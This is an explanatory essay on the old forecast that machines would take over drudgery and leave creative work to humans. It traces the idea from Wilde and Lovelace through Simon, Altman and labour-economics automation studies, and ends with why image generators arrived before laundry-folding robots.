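# The forecast that machines would take the drudgery and leave creative work to humans

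## Who forecast that machines would take the drudgery, and what did they predict?

The drudgery-first forecast is the claim that machines will take over routine, dull or dangerous work first, and creative and intellectual work last or never. Forms of it go back at least to the nineteenth century. It became widely debated in 2022, when companies began releasing popular generative AI, which learns from large collections of text, images or sound and produces new examples on request. The company OpenAI released DALL·E 2, which made pictures from typed descriptions, and ChatGPT, which wrote essays and verse. Neither could do physical chores such as cleaning a bathroom, and many people concluded that the forecast had the order backwards.

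People have used much the same words for three different claims, and whether the forecast came true depends on which one is meant. The capability forecast is that machines will manage dull and physical work before they can paint, compose or reason. The jobs forecast is that drivers and assembly workers will lose paid work early, and illustrators and scientists late. The third claim is a hope about how life should be arranged, with machines doing what people dislike so that people have time for what they enjoy.

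A machine may be able to do work that employers still give to people, because people are cheaper or because customers want a person. If a robot folded shirts perfectly but cost as much as a house, laundries would still have people do the folding, even though a machine could do it. Hoping for such a robot is also different from predicting one.

The jobs forecast also needs to distinguish a job from the individual tasks that make it up. An illustrator talks to clients, sketches, redraws, finishes the picture and collects payment. Software that produces the finished picture does one of these tasks. Whether the illustrator still has a job depends on which tasks remain and whether anyone will pay for them.

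### Before the computer

The oldest text that people cite as an ancestor of the forecast is Aristotle's *Politics*, which makes a conditional claim about the demand for labour rather than a prediction. Aristotle writes that if every tool could do its own work on command, with the shuttle weaving and the plectrum touching the lyre without a hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants ...". The remark comes from a discussion of household property, where he is explaining what a slave is for. He doesn't expect tools to start moving by themselves, and he can hardly be hoping to free the slaves, since he goes on to argue that slavery is natural for some people. His two examples also don't support the idea that machines would take drudgery before creative work, because one is weaving and the other is music.

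The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about what a machine could do. Her *Notes by the Translator* (1843) accompanied her translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Readers often take this as a denial that machines could ever be creative, but she had written in an earlier note that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. So on her account, music is out of the engine's reach only until someone puts its rules into usable form.

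The fullest early statement of the forecast is in *The Soul of Man*, an essay by the playwright Oscar Wilde, first published in 1891 as *The Soul of Man under Socialism*. Wilde wanted machines to work in the coal mines, stoke the steamers, clean the streets and "run messages on wet days". The state would organise the making of useful things while individuals made beautiful ones. He insisted that all monotonous and unpleasant labour "must be done by machinery", and a few lines later he predicted that it would be, writing that he had "no doubt at all that this is the future of machinery".

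Wilde's prediction depended on common ownership. Under the property system of his day, he observed, one man owned a machine that did the work of five hundred, and the five hundred went hungry. He thought machines were already displacing people from dull work, but he expected this to bring leisure only after a political change.

Wilde says almost nothing about whether machines could make art. He leaves art to people because he defines a work of art as "the unique result of a unique temperament", and he thinks an artist who starts supplying what other people want has become a tradesman. By that standard, an illustrator who draws a cereal box to a client's brief isn't making art. Much of what we now call creative work therefore falls outside what Wilde meant to keep for humans.

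### The automation debate

In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) grouped the fears of the time into three: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent and even creative enough to push most humans into an inferior position, and that humans would hand their important decisions over to them. Burck dismissed the fear of unemployment. He expected history to remember the computer as the invention that kept the American economy growing.

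Burck was sceptical about machine creativity, on grounds close to Lovelace's. He argued that a researcher could get nothing "original" out of the machine without first having "painstakingly instructed it how to be original". He said nobody had yet programmed what competent judges would call true creativity, partly because nobody had adequately defined it. He also thought a creative person brought more to the work than problem-solving skill, including temper, glands, illusions and even a preferred kind of liquor. He relied mainly on Arthur Samuel, a consultant to IBM's director of research, who had written a checkers program that regularly beat him. Samuel held that a machine could do such things only after people had understood them well enough to show it how, so people would stay ahead of machines.

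Burck thus held that creativity is hard for machines, which is half of the capability forecast. His case against machine creativity does not include the other half, that machines would master physical drudgery early. This matters for judging the forecast later, because someone can be wrong about creativity without being wrong about physical drudgery.

### Did everybody think so?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "everybody thought" AI would do physical labour first, then some cognitive labour, then hard cognitive labour such as programming, and creative work last, if ever. He is quoted in *Sam Altman* (Ivanov, 2023), an essay by an artist unhappy with the outcome. His account may be a fair description of popular opinion around 2010, but as history it leaves out some of the field's founders.

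The proposers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which many regard as the birth of AI as a discipline, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its key aims, according to the survey article *Computer Models of Creativity*. The people building the programs were optimistic, but the article acknowledges that many people, including hard-headed scientists, doubted or denied that a computer could ever be creative.

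The boldest forecasters were Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a lecture that Simon delivered in 1957 and the journal *Operations Research* printed early in 1958, they made four predictions for the next ten years, none of them about drudgery. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions at length.

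Simon and Newell divided problems into well-structured ones, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, and ill-structured ones, where the goal is vague or no workable procedure exists. They admitted that computing had so far done more for "the factory manager and the production-scheduling clerk" than for the vice-president. So in the offices of 1957 they saw something like a pattern of machines taking routine work first. They expected that pattern to break soon, because researchers were learning to program heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. It seemed to them that people use heuristics to handle ill-structured problems.

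They already had an example to support the music prediction. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, and a judge Simon considered competent had found the result aesthetically interesting. BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* describes how the machine's best-known piece, Hiller and Isaacson's string quartet the *Illiac Suite*, was composed. The program generated notes semi-randomly, using Markov chains, in which the odds for each note depend on what came just before. It then tested the notes against rules of classical harmony and counterpoint and kept only those that passed. This was very nearly what Lovelace had asked for, since somebody had written down enough of the rules.

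The forecast's timing was badly off. Burck reported that Simon still stood by it in 1964, with three years left, but a computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the lecture. The episode is good evidence that informed people expected early success in intellectual and artistic work, but not that they knew how to achieve it.

Simon came closer to predicting the reverse order in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?". He argued that engineers would be able to automate flexible thinking long before flexible eyes, hands and legs, and that people would keep an advantage in work that needs all of these in unprepared surroundings. Roboticists later made a similar observation, now called Moravec's paradox, that it is easier to make computers pass adult reasoning tests than to give them a small child's perception and movement.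 Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, and his forecast is almost the opposite of the one that Altman attributed to everybody.

Novelists also imagined machines doing creative work. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a machine called the versificator composes popular songs with no human help, and the hero listens to a woman singing one of them while she pegs out washing by hand. Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953) deals with the effect on jobs, as the owner of a story-writing machine pays human authors to give up writing. Both works are satire rather than forecasts, and neither writer predicted when such machines would exist.

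### Altman's change of mind

Altman held something like the forecast, abandoned it in public, and then ran the company whose products led many others to abandon it too. In 2014, when he was president of Y Combinator, a fund for start-up companies, he spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, recalls him telling the audience that a computer doctor would beat a human one at crunching numbers, but that he thought useful computer systems were still a very long way off for cases that called for judgment, creativity or empathy.

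He was less sure than that sounds, and did not rule out creative machines. The following year Altman (2015), in *Machine Intelligence*, conceded that forty years of work had brought little progress on learning and creativity, but suggested that creativity might be "just an emergent property of a small number of algorithms" running on a great deal of computing power.

By 2021 Sam Altman expected AI to cut costs in a different order, with the cost of work done on computers falling faster than the cost of physical work. SwipeFile's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024), a page on a marketing site, describes his tweet of 13 June 2021 making this prediction. Early in 2022, at a seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he expected the price of intellectual labour "to come way down", with enormous effects on wages for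 cognitive work. Both predictions concerned the economics of desk work in general, and at the seminar he did not single out the arts.

When the image generator DALL·E 2 launched in April 2022, Altman wrote in *DALL•E 2* that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier had been that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and "maybe someday" creative work. It now looked as if things would "go in the opposite order". He noted that DALL·E 2 could produce a "complete work", while the programming assistant Copilot was still very far from writing a full program. He thought this might be an early sign of AI's effect on labour markets.

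People who quote the post usually miss that Altman also expected AI to improve many existing jobs "by doing the boring bits well". This applies the drudgery-first idea to the tasks within a job. Both predictions could be true: software could reach illustration before plumbing and still take over an illustrator's invoices before the drawing. Finding out would require looking at individual tasks, because a ranking of whole fields doesn't show which parts of a job software takes over first.

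Sam Altman gave the old forecast in most detail to the podcast host Joe Rogan. In PowerfulJRE's *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, he said that ten years earlier he would have expected AI to drive trucks, do factory work and handle heavy machinery first, then do some cognitive labour. He would have expected proving theorems, discovering new science and writing code to be much harder, and creative jobs to come last, perhaps never. He now saw creative work coming first, coding second, other cognitive work third and humanoid robots last.

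He added that AI was for the time being "much better at doing tasks than doing jobs" and that the human was still necessary. This is a large qualification, because the old forecast, as he told it, was about AI coming for people's jobs, while his evidence for the reversal was about what AI could do. Taken strictly, his remarks to Rogan support the view that the forecast was backwards about AI's capabilities, but they leave undecided whether it was backwards about jobs.

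On 17 October 2023, Altman told the audience at the *Wall Street Journal*'s conference that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought." Jones pointed out that Altman was one of those people. Altman added that ten years earlier he would not have predicted GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model.

### Laundry and dishes

The best-known recent expression of the complaint is a social media post published on 29 March 2024 by Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy writer and artist living in Virginia. She wrote that AI was being pushed in the wrong direction. "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes", she explained, so that she would be free for art and writing, but she was being offered the reverse. Hidde de Vries, who copied the text onto his blog, found it on Threads, while the quotation site WIST (2026) gives Twitter as the source. Upworthy's *Author explains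 why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art* reports that the post drew nearly three million views in less than a week on Twitter, by then renamed X.

Maciejewska's post states a preference, though people often quote it as a verdict on the forecast. She did not claim that anyone had promised her a laundry robot or that one was coming, and she could still object to machines doing her writing even if a good laundry robot went on sale. Altman's examples of drudgery were paid work in trucks and factories, while hers were housework, which is mostly unpaid, so a machine that did it would put few people out of a job. Like Wilde, she hoped machines would take the drudgery, but she did not express his confidence that they would.

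Romero (2025), in *Why I Don’t Want AI to Do My Chores*, accepts much of her preference. He doesn't think owning a washing machine satisfies it, since someone still has to load and empty the machine, and appliances in general have taken over only some of the tasks. But he disagrees that chores are something to be rid of. He argues that they hold a "hidden joy" because they are the most ordinary way people exercise control over their own lives, and that disabled people who cannot do them know this best. He also dislikes the habit of judging a technology by what it fails to do.

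The complaint about attitude would apply to almost any criticism of a product. The argument about joy is stronger because it opposes one preference with another, but it doesn't show that Maciejewska is wrong about her own dishes. Wilde had written that sweeping a slushy crossing in an east wind with joy "would be appalling", and Romero might well reply that a warm kitchen is different. If drudgery means work that the person doing it dislikes, washing the same dishes can be drudgery in one house and not in another, so a forecast about drudgery in that sense can't be checked without asking the people who do the work.

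## Why did labour economists expect creative work to be safe?

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the labour economists Autor, Levy and Murnane credit Herbert Simon's 1960 essay on machines and managers with many of the ideas behind their task model. Much later research on automation builds on that model. They wanted to know why firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They broke jobs into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do, rather than comparing diplomas.

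### The task model

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them as code. The distinction doesn't depend on whether anybody enjoys the task. They also separated manual tasks from those that consist of thinking or dealing with people, which gave them four groups and a prediction for each.

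On this theory, computers should take over much of a bookkeeper's work, because keeping records and doing calculations are routine thinking. An assembly worker who fits the same part to every car does routine manual work and should lose it to machines as well. Cleaning is also manual, but no two rooms are cluttered in the same way, and nobody can write down rules that cover them all. Driving a truck through traffic is non-routine for the same reason. Autor and colleagues expected computers to make little difference to either job. They don't discuss illustrators, but they list creativity among the demands that "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", which puts drawing a picture alongside legal writing and medical diagnosis. They expected computers to help people do this kind of work and so raise demand for those workers.

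A short equation explains why. Output Q is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where R is the routine work that people do, N is their non-routine work and C is the work of computers. Computers and routine workers simply add up inside the bracket, so one can replace the other, and when computing gets cheaper the pay for a unit of routine work falls with it. Non-routine work multiplies whatever is in the bracket. An extra unit of it is worth β × ((R + C)/N)^(1−β), which rises as firms buy computers. If β is one half and computers quadruple the amount of routine work done, an extra hour of non-routine work becomes twice as valuable. The equation leaves out cleaners and drivers, because computers seemed neither to replace their work nor to improve it much.

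Bookkeepers and assembly workers have typically earned more than cleaners and less than managers or lawyers, so the task model implies losses in the middle of the pay scale, while cleaning and illustration both survive. Because the model implies that some of the dullest and worst-paid work in the economy was fairly safe from computers, it differs from the forecast that machines would take the drudgery first, though people often remember it as a version of that forecast.

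American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the forecast about routine work. Autor and colleagues measured how much of each kind of task the average job involved, with the 1960 average set at the 50th percentile. Routine thinking became more common in the 1960s, then fell faster in each later decade, reaching about the 44th percentile by 1998. Non-routine analysis had risen to about the 59th by then. Non-routine manual work fell throughout, but it was already falling in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers, and the fall almost stopped in the 1990s.

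### Polanyi's paradox

Labour economists expected cleaners and illustrators to be safe from automation because both rely on skills they can't fully explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." Studying the theory of the motorcar doesn't teach someone to drive, and knowing the rules of rhyme doesn't give a reader what he gets from a poem. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, argued that this gap between what people can do and what they can explain accounted for much of the history of computerization. A programmer can't write down a rule that nobody can state, and this limit applies to cleaning as well as to composing music, where Lovelace had already set the same condition.

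The paradox protects work from automation only as long as programmers have to write out the rules for a task. Autor and colleagues knew this in 2003. They mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, only in a footnote, because such software had played little part in the computer revolution until then. By 2014 it was playing a larger part, but according to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, Autor still thought the obstacles to replacing people in tasks that need flexibility, judgment and common sense were immense.

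### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne thought machines could already do more than routine work. In 2003 Autor and colleagues had given driving in city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of non-routine tasks, but Frey and Osborne (2013) pointed out in *The Future of Employment* that machines could now do much of both. They argued that, with enough data, almost any task could already be automated unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered home; social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for someone; and creative intelligence.

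If machines could learn unwritten rules from examples, Polanyi's paradox no longer protected artists, so Frey and Osborne needed another reason to think them safe. They thought machines could already produce novelty, since a program called AARON had made thousands of line drawings. The hard part was stating what makes a new thing good, clearly enough to encode it, when tastes vary between cultures and change over time. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next decades unless engineers solved this problem.

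They then estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled them by hand. An occupation got a 1 if current equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers and taxi drivers got a 1, while fashion designers and physicists got a 0.

They took their descriptions of each occupation from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that draws on surveys of people who do the work. They used nine of its ratings to represent the bottlenecks. For example, originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity, and finger dexterity was one of three ratings for perception and manipulation.

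A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the 70 labels varied with the nine ratings. It gave each occupation a hidden score f and converted it to a probability, P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero means even odds. Occupations with similar ratings get similar probabilities. The relation between the ratings and the score need not be a straight line, and one rating may affect the score only when another is high.

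Lastly, Frey and Osborne added up how many people worked in each occupation, and found that those with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of US employment. In the terms of the previous section, this was a capability forecast. They put the timing at "perhaps a decade or two" and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, but the 47% figure became famous and many people have quoted it as a forecast of job losses.

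| Job | Effect of computers according to Autor and colleagues | Probability of automation according to Frey and Osborne |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Replace much of the work | 0.98 |
| Assembly worker | Replace much of the work | 0.97 |
| Truck driver | Little effect | 0.79 |
| Cleaner (janitor) | Little effect | 0.66 |
| Illustrator (with other fine artists) | Assist (inferred) | 0.042 |

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of computerisation at 0.023 for art directors and 0.11 for reporters. They wrote that algorithms would probably end up better than human programmers, yet their classifier gave applications developers 0.042, the same as illustrators. Computer programmers, which O*NET treats as a separate occupation, got 0.48.

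The two studies disagree about drivers and cleaners. Low-paid service work's share of US working hours rose by 30% between 1980 and 2005. Frey and Osborne expected that growth to end, because computers would now replace mainly low-skill and low-wage workers. They predicted a wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown until engineers had worked out how to give computers creative and social intelligence. This comes much closer to the drudgery-first forecast than the task model does.

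### Did the labels decide the answer?

Two years later Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) studied creative work in *Creativity vs. Robots*, published by the British innovation charity Nesta. They used the same kind of classifier to estimate how creative each occupation was, training it on 59 US occupations that matched a British government list of creative ones and 61 that they judged not to be creative. They estimated that 21% of US employment was highly creative and that 86% of the people in it were at low or no risk of automation. In the UK the figures were 24% and 87%. Bakhshi and Windsor (2015), in *The Creative Economy and the Future of Employment*, compared that 87% with 40% for the UK workforce as a whole.

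Most people in the highly creative group worked outside the arts, in jobs such as civil engineer, software developer and marketing director. Arts and media occupations made up only about 1% of the US workforce. None of the group's jobs in either country were in the high-risk category, and Bakhshi and colleagues took this as support for the idea that creativity is a bottleneck to automation.

The link between creative occupations and low automation risk is weak support for the forecast, because both estimates rely partly on the same rating. The US automation probabilities came from the 2013 study, which used originality as one of the ratings that set them. The estimates of how creative each occupation was also used O*NET ratings, including originality. Creative occupations would therefore tend to get low automation probabilities whatever machines can do.

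Frey and Osborne's 2013 study is open to a similar objection. They believed that creativity was a bottleneck to automation, labelled fashion designers as safe, and chose originality as an input, so their result that original work is safe reflects what they already believed. Their accuracy test doesn't answer this objection. They trained the classifier on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, where it scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That score shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, which would also be true if the labels were consistently mistaken.

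Frey and Osborne answered that the classifier could overrule a bad label, and it did overrule some. It gave housekeeping cleaners and waiters, whom they had labelled as safe, probabilities of automation of 0.69 and 0.94, and it gave surveyors, whom they had labelled as automatable, only 0.38. But the classifier could correct a label only by comparing it with the other labels, so it could not correct a belief that all the labellers shared. The objection therefore seems right about creativity. The study extended expert opinion from 70 occupations to 702 but did not test it independently.

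### Second thoughts in 2023

In 2013, Frey and Osborne wrote that a computer would need two things to make a subtle joke: a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way to measure subtlety. In 2023, a year after image generators and ChatGPT became popular, they asked whether they had underestimated the technology, and wrote in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, "We now have both." Language models got the knowledge from enormous amounts of text. Developers used people's reactions to the models' answers to steer the models towards better ones, so people only had to recognise a good joke, without stating what made it good.

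They still expected machines to be better at sequels than at new narratives. They thought a system might write another Batman plot, but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. AI does best when people can specify its goal, and nobody can specify a breakthrough in advance. Marcel Duchamp did not get the idea to exhibit a urinal by analysing Impressionist paintings. They also argued that much of the creativity lies with the person who writes the prompt and chooses among the results.

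Frey and Osborne predicted that AI would expose creators to more competition more than it would replace them. In early experiments, AI tools had helped less skilled writers and programmers most, so they expected many more people to be able to do acceptable work. They compared this to the arrival of Uber. Satellite navigation had made knowledge of a city's streets less valuable, and newcomers started driving. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10%, though the number of jobs did not fall. Because audiences have limited time, Frey and Osborne doubted that demand for cheaper content would grow enough to protect pay. They expected established creators to earn less, while some newcomers would earn more than in their old jobs.

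This is the most useful part of the reappraisal, because a count of jobs would miss an illustrator who still has work but earns less from it. The comparison with Uber is weak in one respect, because a passenger still needs a driver, while a client with an image generator may not need an illustrator at all. The losses that researchers have since measured among freelancers could come from lower pay for their work or from clients no longer needing them.

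Frey and Osborne's expectations of the technology have aged less well. They suspected that language models were already near their upper limit, doubted that scaling them up would widen the scope of automation much, and thought the models would compete with average talent, not with stars. Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. A specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof uses a completely new construction.

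Frey and Osborne could fairly reply that they had made an exception for major breakthroughs, and that developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models. They could also say that a film, unlike a proof, can't be tested for correctness. Their doubts about radically new art may still be right, but machines are clearly no longer limited to average talent.

They had also become more cautious about driving, and expected driverless vehicles to stay in structured places such as mines and warehouses for the time being. Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Their 2013 estimate, which gave taxi drivers a 0.89 probability of automation, now looks like the better judgment.

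### How exposure measures rank the same jobs

Since 2023 many researchers have measured a job's exposure, which is how far AI could perform or speed up its tasks. This is a more modest question than whether a machine could do the whole job. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 19% of US workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. Writers and translators were among the most exposed, while dishwashers and cement masons had no exposed tasks. The ratings were based on judgment, partly people's and partly that of the language model GPT-4.

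*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matched 200,000 anonymised conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to the work activities listed in O*NET, then scored occupations by how often and how successfully people used AI for those activities. Translators came first, and writers and authors were in the top five. Dishwashers, roofers and housekeeping cleaners were near the bottom. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had put the probability of computerisation at 0.038 for writers and authors, 0.69 for housekeeping cleaners, 0.77 for dishwashers and 0.90 for roofers.

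For these occupations the order has almost reversed, but part of the reversal comes from a change in what researchers measure. Frey and Osborne took robots into account, whereas the newer measure is based on chatbots, which can't do physical work, so a roofer would score low on it even if a robot could lay tiles. A high score may also mean either that writers are getting help with their work or that their customers are managing without them. Not all desk jobs changed position, since telemarketers had the highest probability of automation of all 702 occupations in 2013 and scored high again in 2025.

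## Why did machines learn to draw before they learned to fold laundry?

The usual answer is Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them a small child's skills in perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving evolved long before reasoning. Evolution had about a billion years to develop the sensory and motor parts of the brain, he argued, and perhaps less than 100,000 years to work on abstract thought. People are so good at catching a ball that they don't notice how much it involves, but they find logic hard because it is new to the species. An engineer has to build both abilities from scratch, and a machine that catches a ball takes far more work to build than one that plays checkers.

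Moravec did not say where art belongs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that early AI researchers equated intelligence with what educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, and left out aesthetic judgment. If drawing fits into Moravec's scheme at all, some of it belongs with the skills he considered hard for machines, because software that draws a wet street must have learned what wet streets look like. Someone who believed him in 1988 might have expected convincing pictures to come late. Robots' trouble with towels therefore fits his remark well, but the success of image generators doesn't simply confirm it.

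Image generators also avoid the physical part of painting, because they only have to produce a colour for each pixel. A robot painting the same picture in oils would face many of the same difficulties as a robot folding towels.

### Is the paradox true?

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would rate how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then check whether the ratings run in opposite directions. He thinks the pattern looks convincing only because AI researchers ignore most tasks. Judging the brightness of a photograph is easy for both people and machines, so nobody discusses it. Predicting share prices is hard for both, so few serious researchers work on it. That leaves the tasks where people and machines differ, which will show the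 paradox whether or not it holds across all tasks.

He is right that this rules out a general law. A task can still be easy for a person and hard for a machine, and one example, such as folding towels, is enough to show that. But people who use the paradox to forecast need the general law. Without it, they can't predict whether machines will master plumbing or legal work first by asking which feels harder.

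Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary story, because he doubts that machines can learn abstract reasoning separately from other skills. Moravec was thinking of programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks once someone had stated all the rules. Such programs broke down in open-ended situations, where reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines. Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

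An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed nine months later, which makes it hard to keep mathematics on his list of unsolved fields. His essay partly accounts for this by suggesting that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of ways to check it. A program can play millions of chess games and learn immediately which ones it won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Since a computer can check a formal proof, his claim looks wrong about at least one kind of research, though it may still be right about law. But if AI progress depends on checking, the evolutionary age of a skill explains very little.

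Narayanan's best evidence against Moravec is computer vision. Recognising objects used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Machines became dramatically better at it around 2012 and 2013, when researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out in 1988. The evolutionary age of human eyesight didn't change between then and 2013, so it can't have been what held machines back. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, and that anyone who relies on the paradox for reassurance about physical jobs may be surprised.

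### Pictures were plentiful and movements were not

A more direct explanation is the data available to the machines. The web held billions of finished pictures, many with captions, and an enormous amount of text. A typical image generator learns by taking a picture, adding random specks until little else is left, and practising how to remove them with the caption as a guide. After enough practice, it can turn random specks and a new caption into a new picture. It needs only the finished work, so it didn't matter that nobody had recorded how the illustrators moved their hands.

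Software had got around Polanyi's paradox for pictures by learning from examples, but for housework there were hardly any examples of the right kind. A robot can't learn from a photograph of a folded towel where to grip, how hard to pull or what to do when a corner slips, so researchers had to create the examples they needed. For *RDT2*, a robot model presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, people used a hand-held device to record more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations, which would take one person almost five years of forty-hour weeks. The robot company Figure announced in *Project Go-Big* that it would build its own collection with the help of Brookfield, a property firm that owns over 100,000 homes.

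Figure has since run an experiment that supports this explanation. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered, and had the robots tidy up toys, make beds and fold towels. It compared two versions of its software that had the same design and the same training on those chores, but only one had first been trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. The version trained on Index succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) and the other in 9%, according to 爱范儿's Chinese report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

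The scoring was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety. But the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new rooms and objects, not new kinds of work. Figure was also testing its own product, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (2026) reports that others in the field say the model doesn't generalise at all. Even if they are right, the gap between 9% and 56% is good evidence that a shortage of recorded movement was a large part of the problem.

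The shortage may not last. Figure says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it would add 10,000 hours, the amount used for *RDT2*, in under five hours.

### What a mistake costs

Generators could also become useful while they were still unreliable. If only one picture in five is good enough to use, a designer who asks for ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one good picture, and can delete the rest. If a robot handles each dish correctly 98% of the time, its chance of putting away twenty dishes without an accident is about 67% (0.98^20), so about one load in three goes wrong. The robot is far more reliable at each attempt, but its mistakes can break dishes and can't be deleted like a bad picture.

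Chores also leave little room for error. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes slippery and fragile dishes that have to go into racks with about a centimetre to spare. Cloth is difficult for a different reason. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel keeps changing shape, so the robot can't memorise its geometry or rely on one correct place to hold it.

Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robots for the research group Epoch AI, note that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They found robots delivering food, carrying goods and inspecting pipelines commercially, while most work that involves handling objects was still in the laboratory. When a car drives itself on an empty road, small errors of position rarely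 matter, but a crash can kill someone. That risk helps explain why Waymo had been testing on public roads for more than fifteen years by the time Narayanan wrote.

Finally, software is easier to distribute than robots. A company with a working image generator can offer it to everyone with an internet connection, as long as it has the computers to run it, but someone has to build, deliver and repair every robot. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) cites a count of roughly 7,000 humanoid robots in industrial and professional use in 2025. This difference helps to explain why so many people used a machine that could draw before they used one that could tidy, though it doesn't explain why robots were worse at their work.

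### Chores that went without a robot

The comparison between drawing and laundry leaves out most of the drudgery that machines have already taken. Lamplighters used to walk the streets at dusk, climbing a ladder to light each gas lamp. Electric lamps could all be turned on from a single switch, which made the walking and climbing unnecessary without anyone building a machine to do either.

The washing machine is a similar case. A person washing by hand rubs each shirt against a board, but the machine turns the clothes in a drum of soapy water, so it doesn't need to locate the sleeves. Its inventors changed the job until a simple machine could do it. They didn't find a way to do the same for folding, so people still fold their clothes by hand.

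"Laundry" now mainly means the parts of the job that nobody managed to redesign, and it isn't surprising that these are hard for robots. Narayanan makes a similar complaint about selective lists of tasks. Judging the forecast by the chores people still do leaves out the ones machines took over long ago.

Redesign also explains why warehouses are ahead of homes in using robots. A company can arrange the shelves, bins and floor to suit its machines. Amazon has installed more than a million robotic units, according to Rivière and Denain, though most have little autonomy. Its Vulcan arm picks and stows items as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area closed to people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Another robot, Stretch, appears to unload heavy boxes from containers faster than a person. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such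 systems work more than 99% of the time.

Humanoid robots, which are meant to fit into places built for people, have done much less. Agility Robotics has sold them for longer than its rivals have, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362 and that only one customer had confirmed a working deployment.

### Robots and driverless cars in late 2026

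Robots can fold laundry, but they are slow and handle some items better than others. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain reported that robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. They took about five times as long as a person to fold towels and at least ten times as long to fold jeans. Another company, DYNA Robotics, had folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the clients' quality checks. But towels from a commercial laundry vary much less than a family's clothes.

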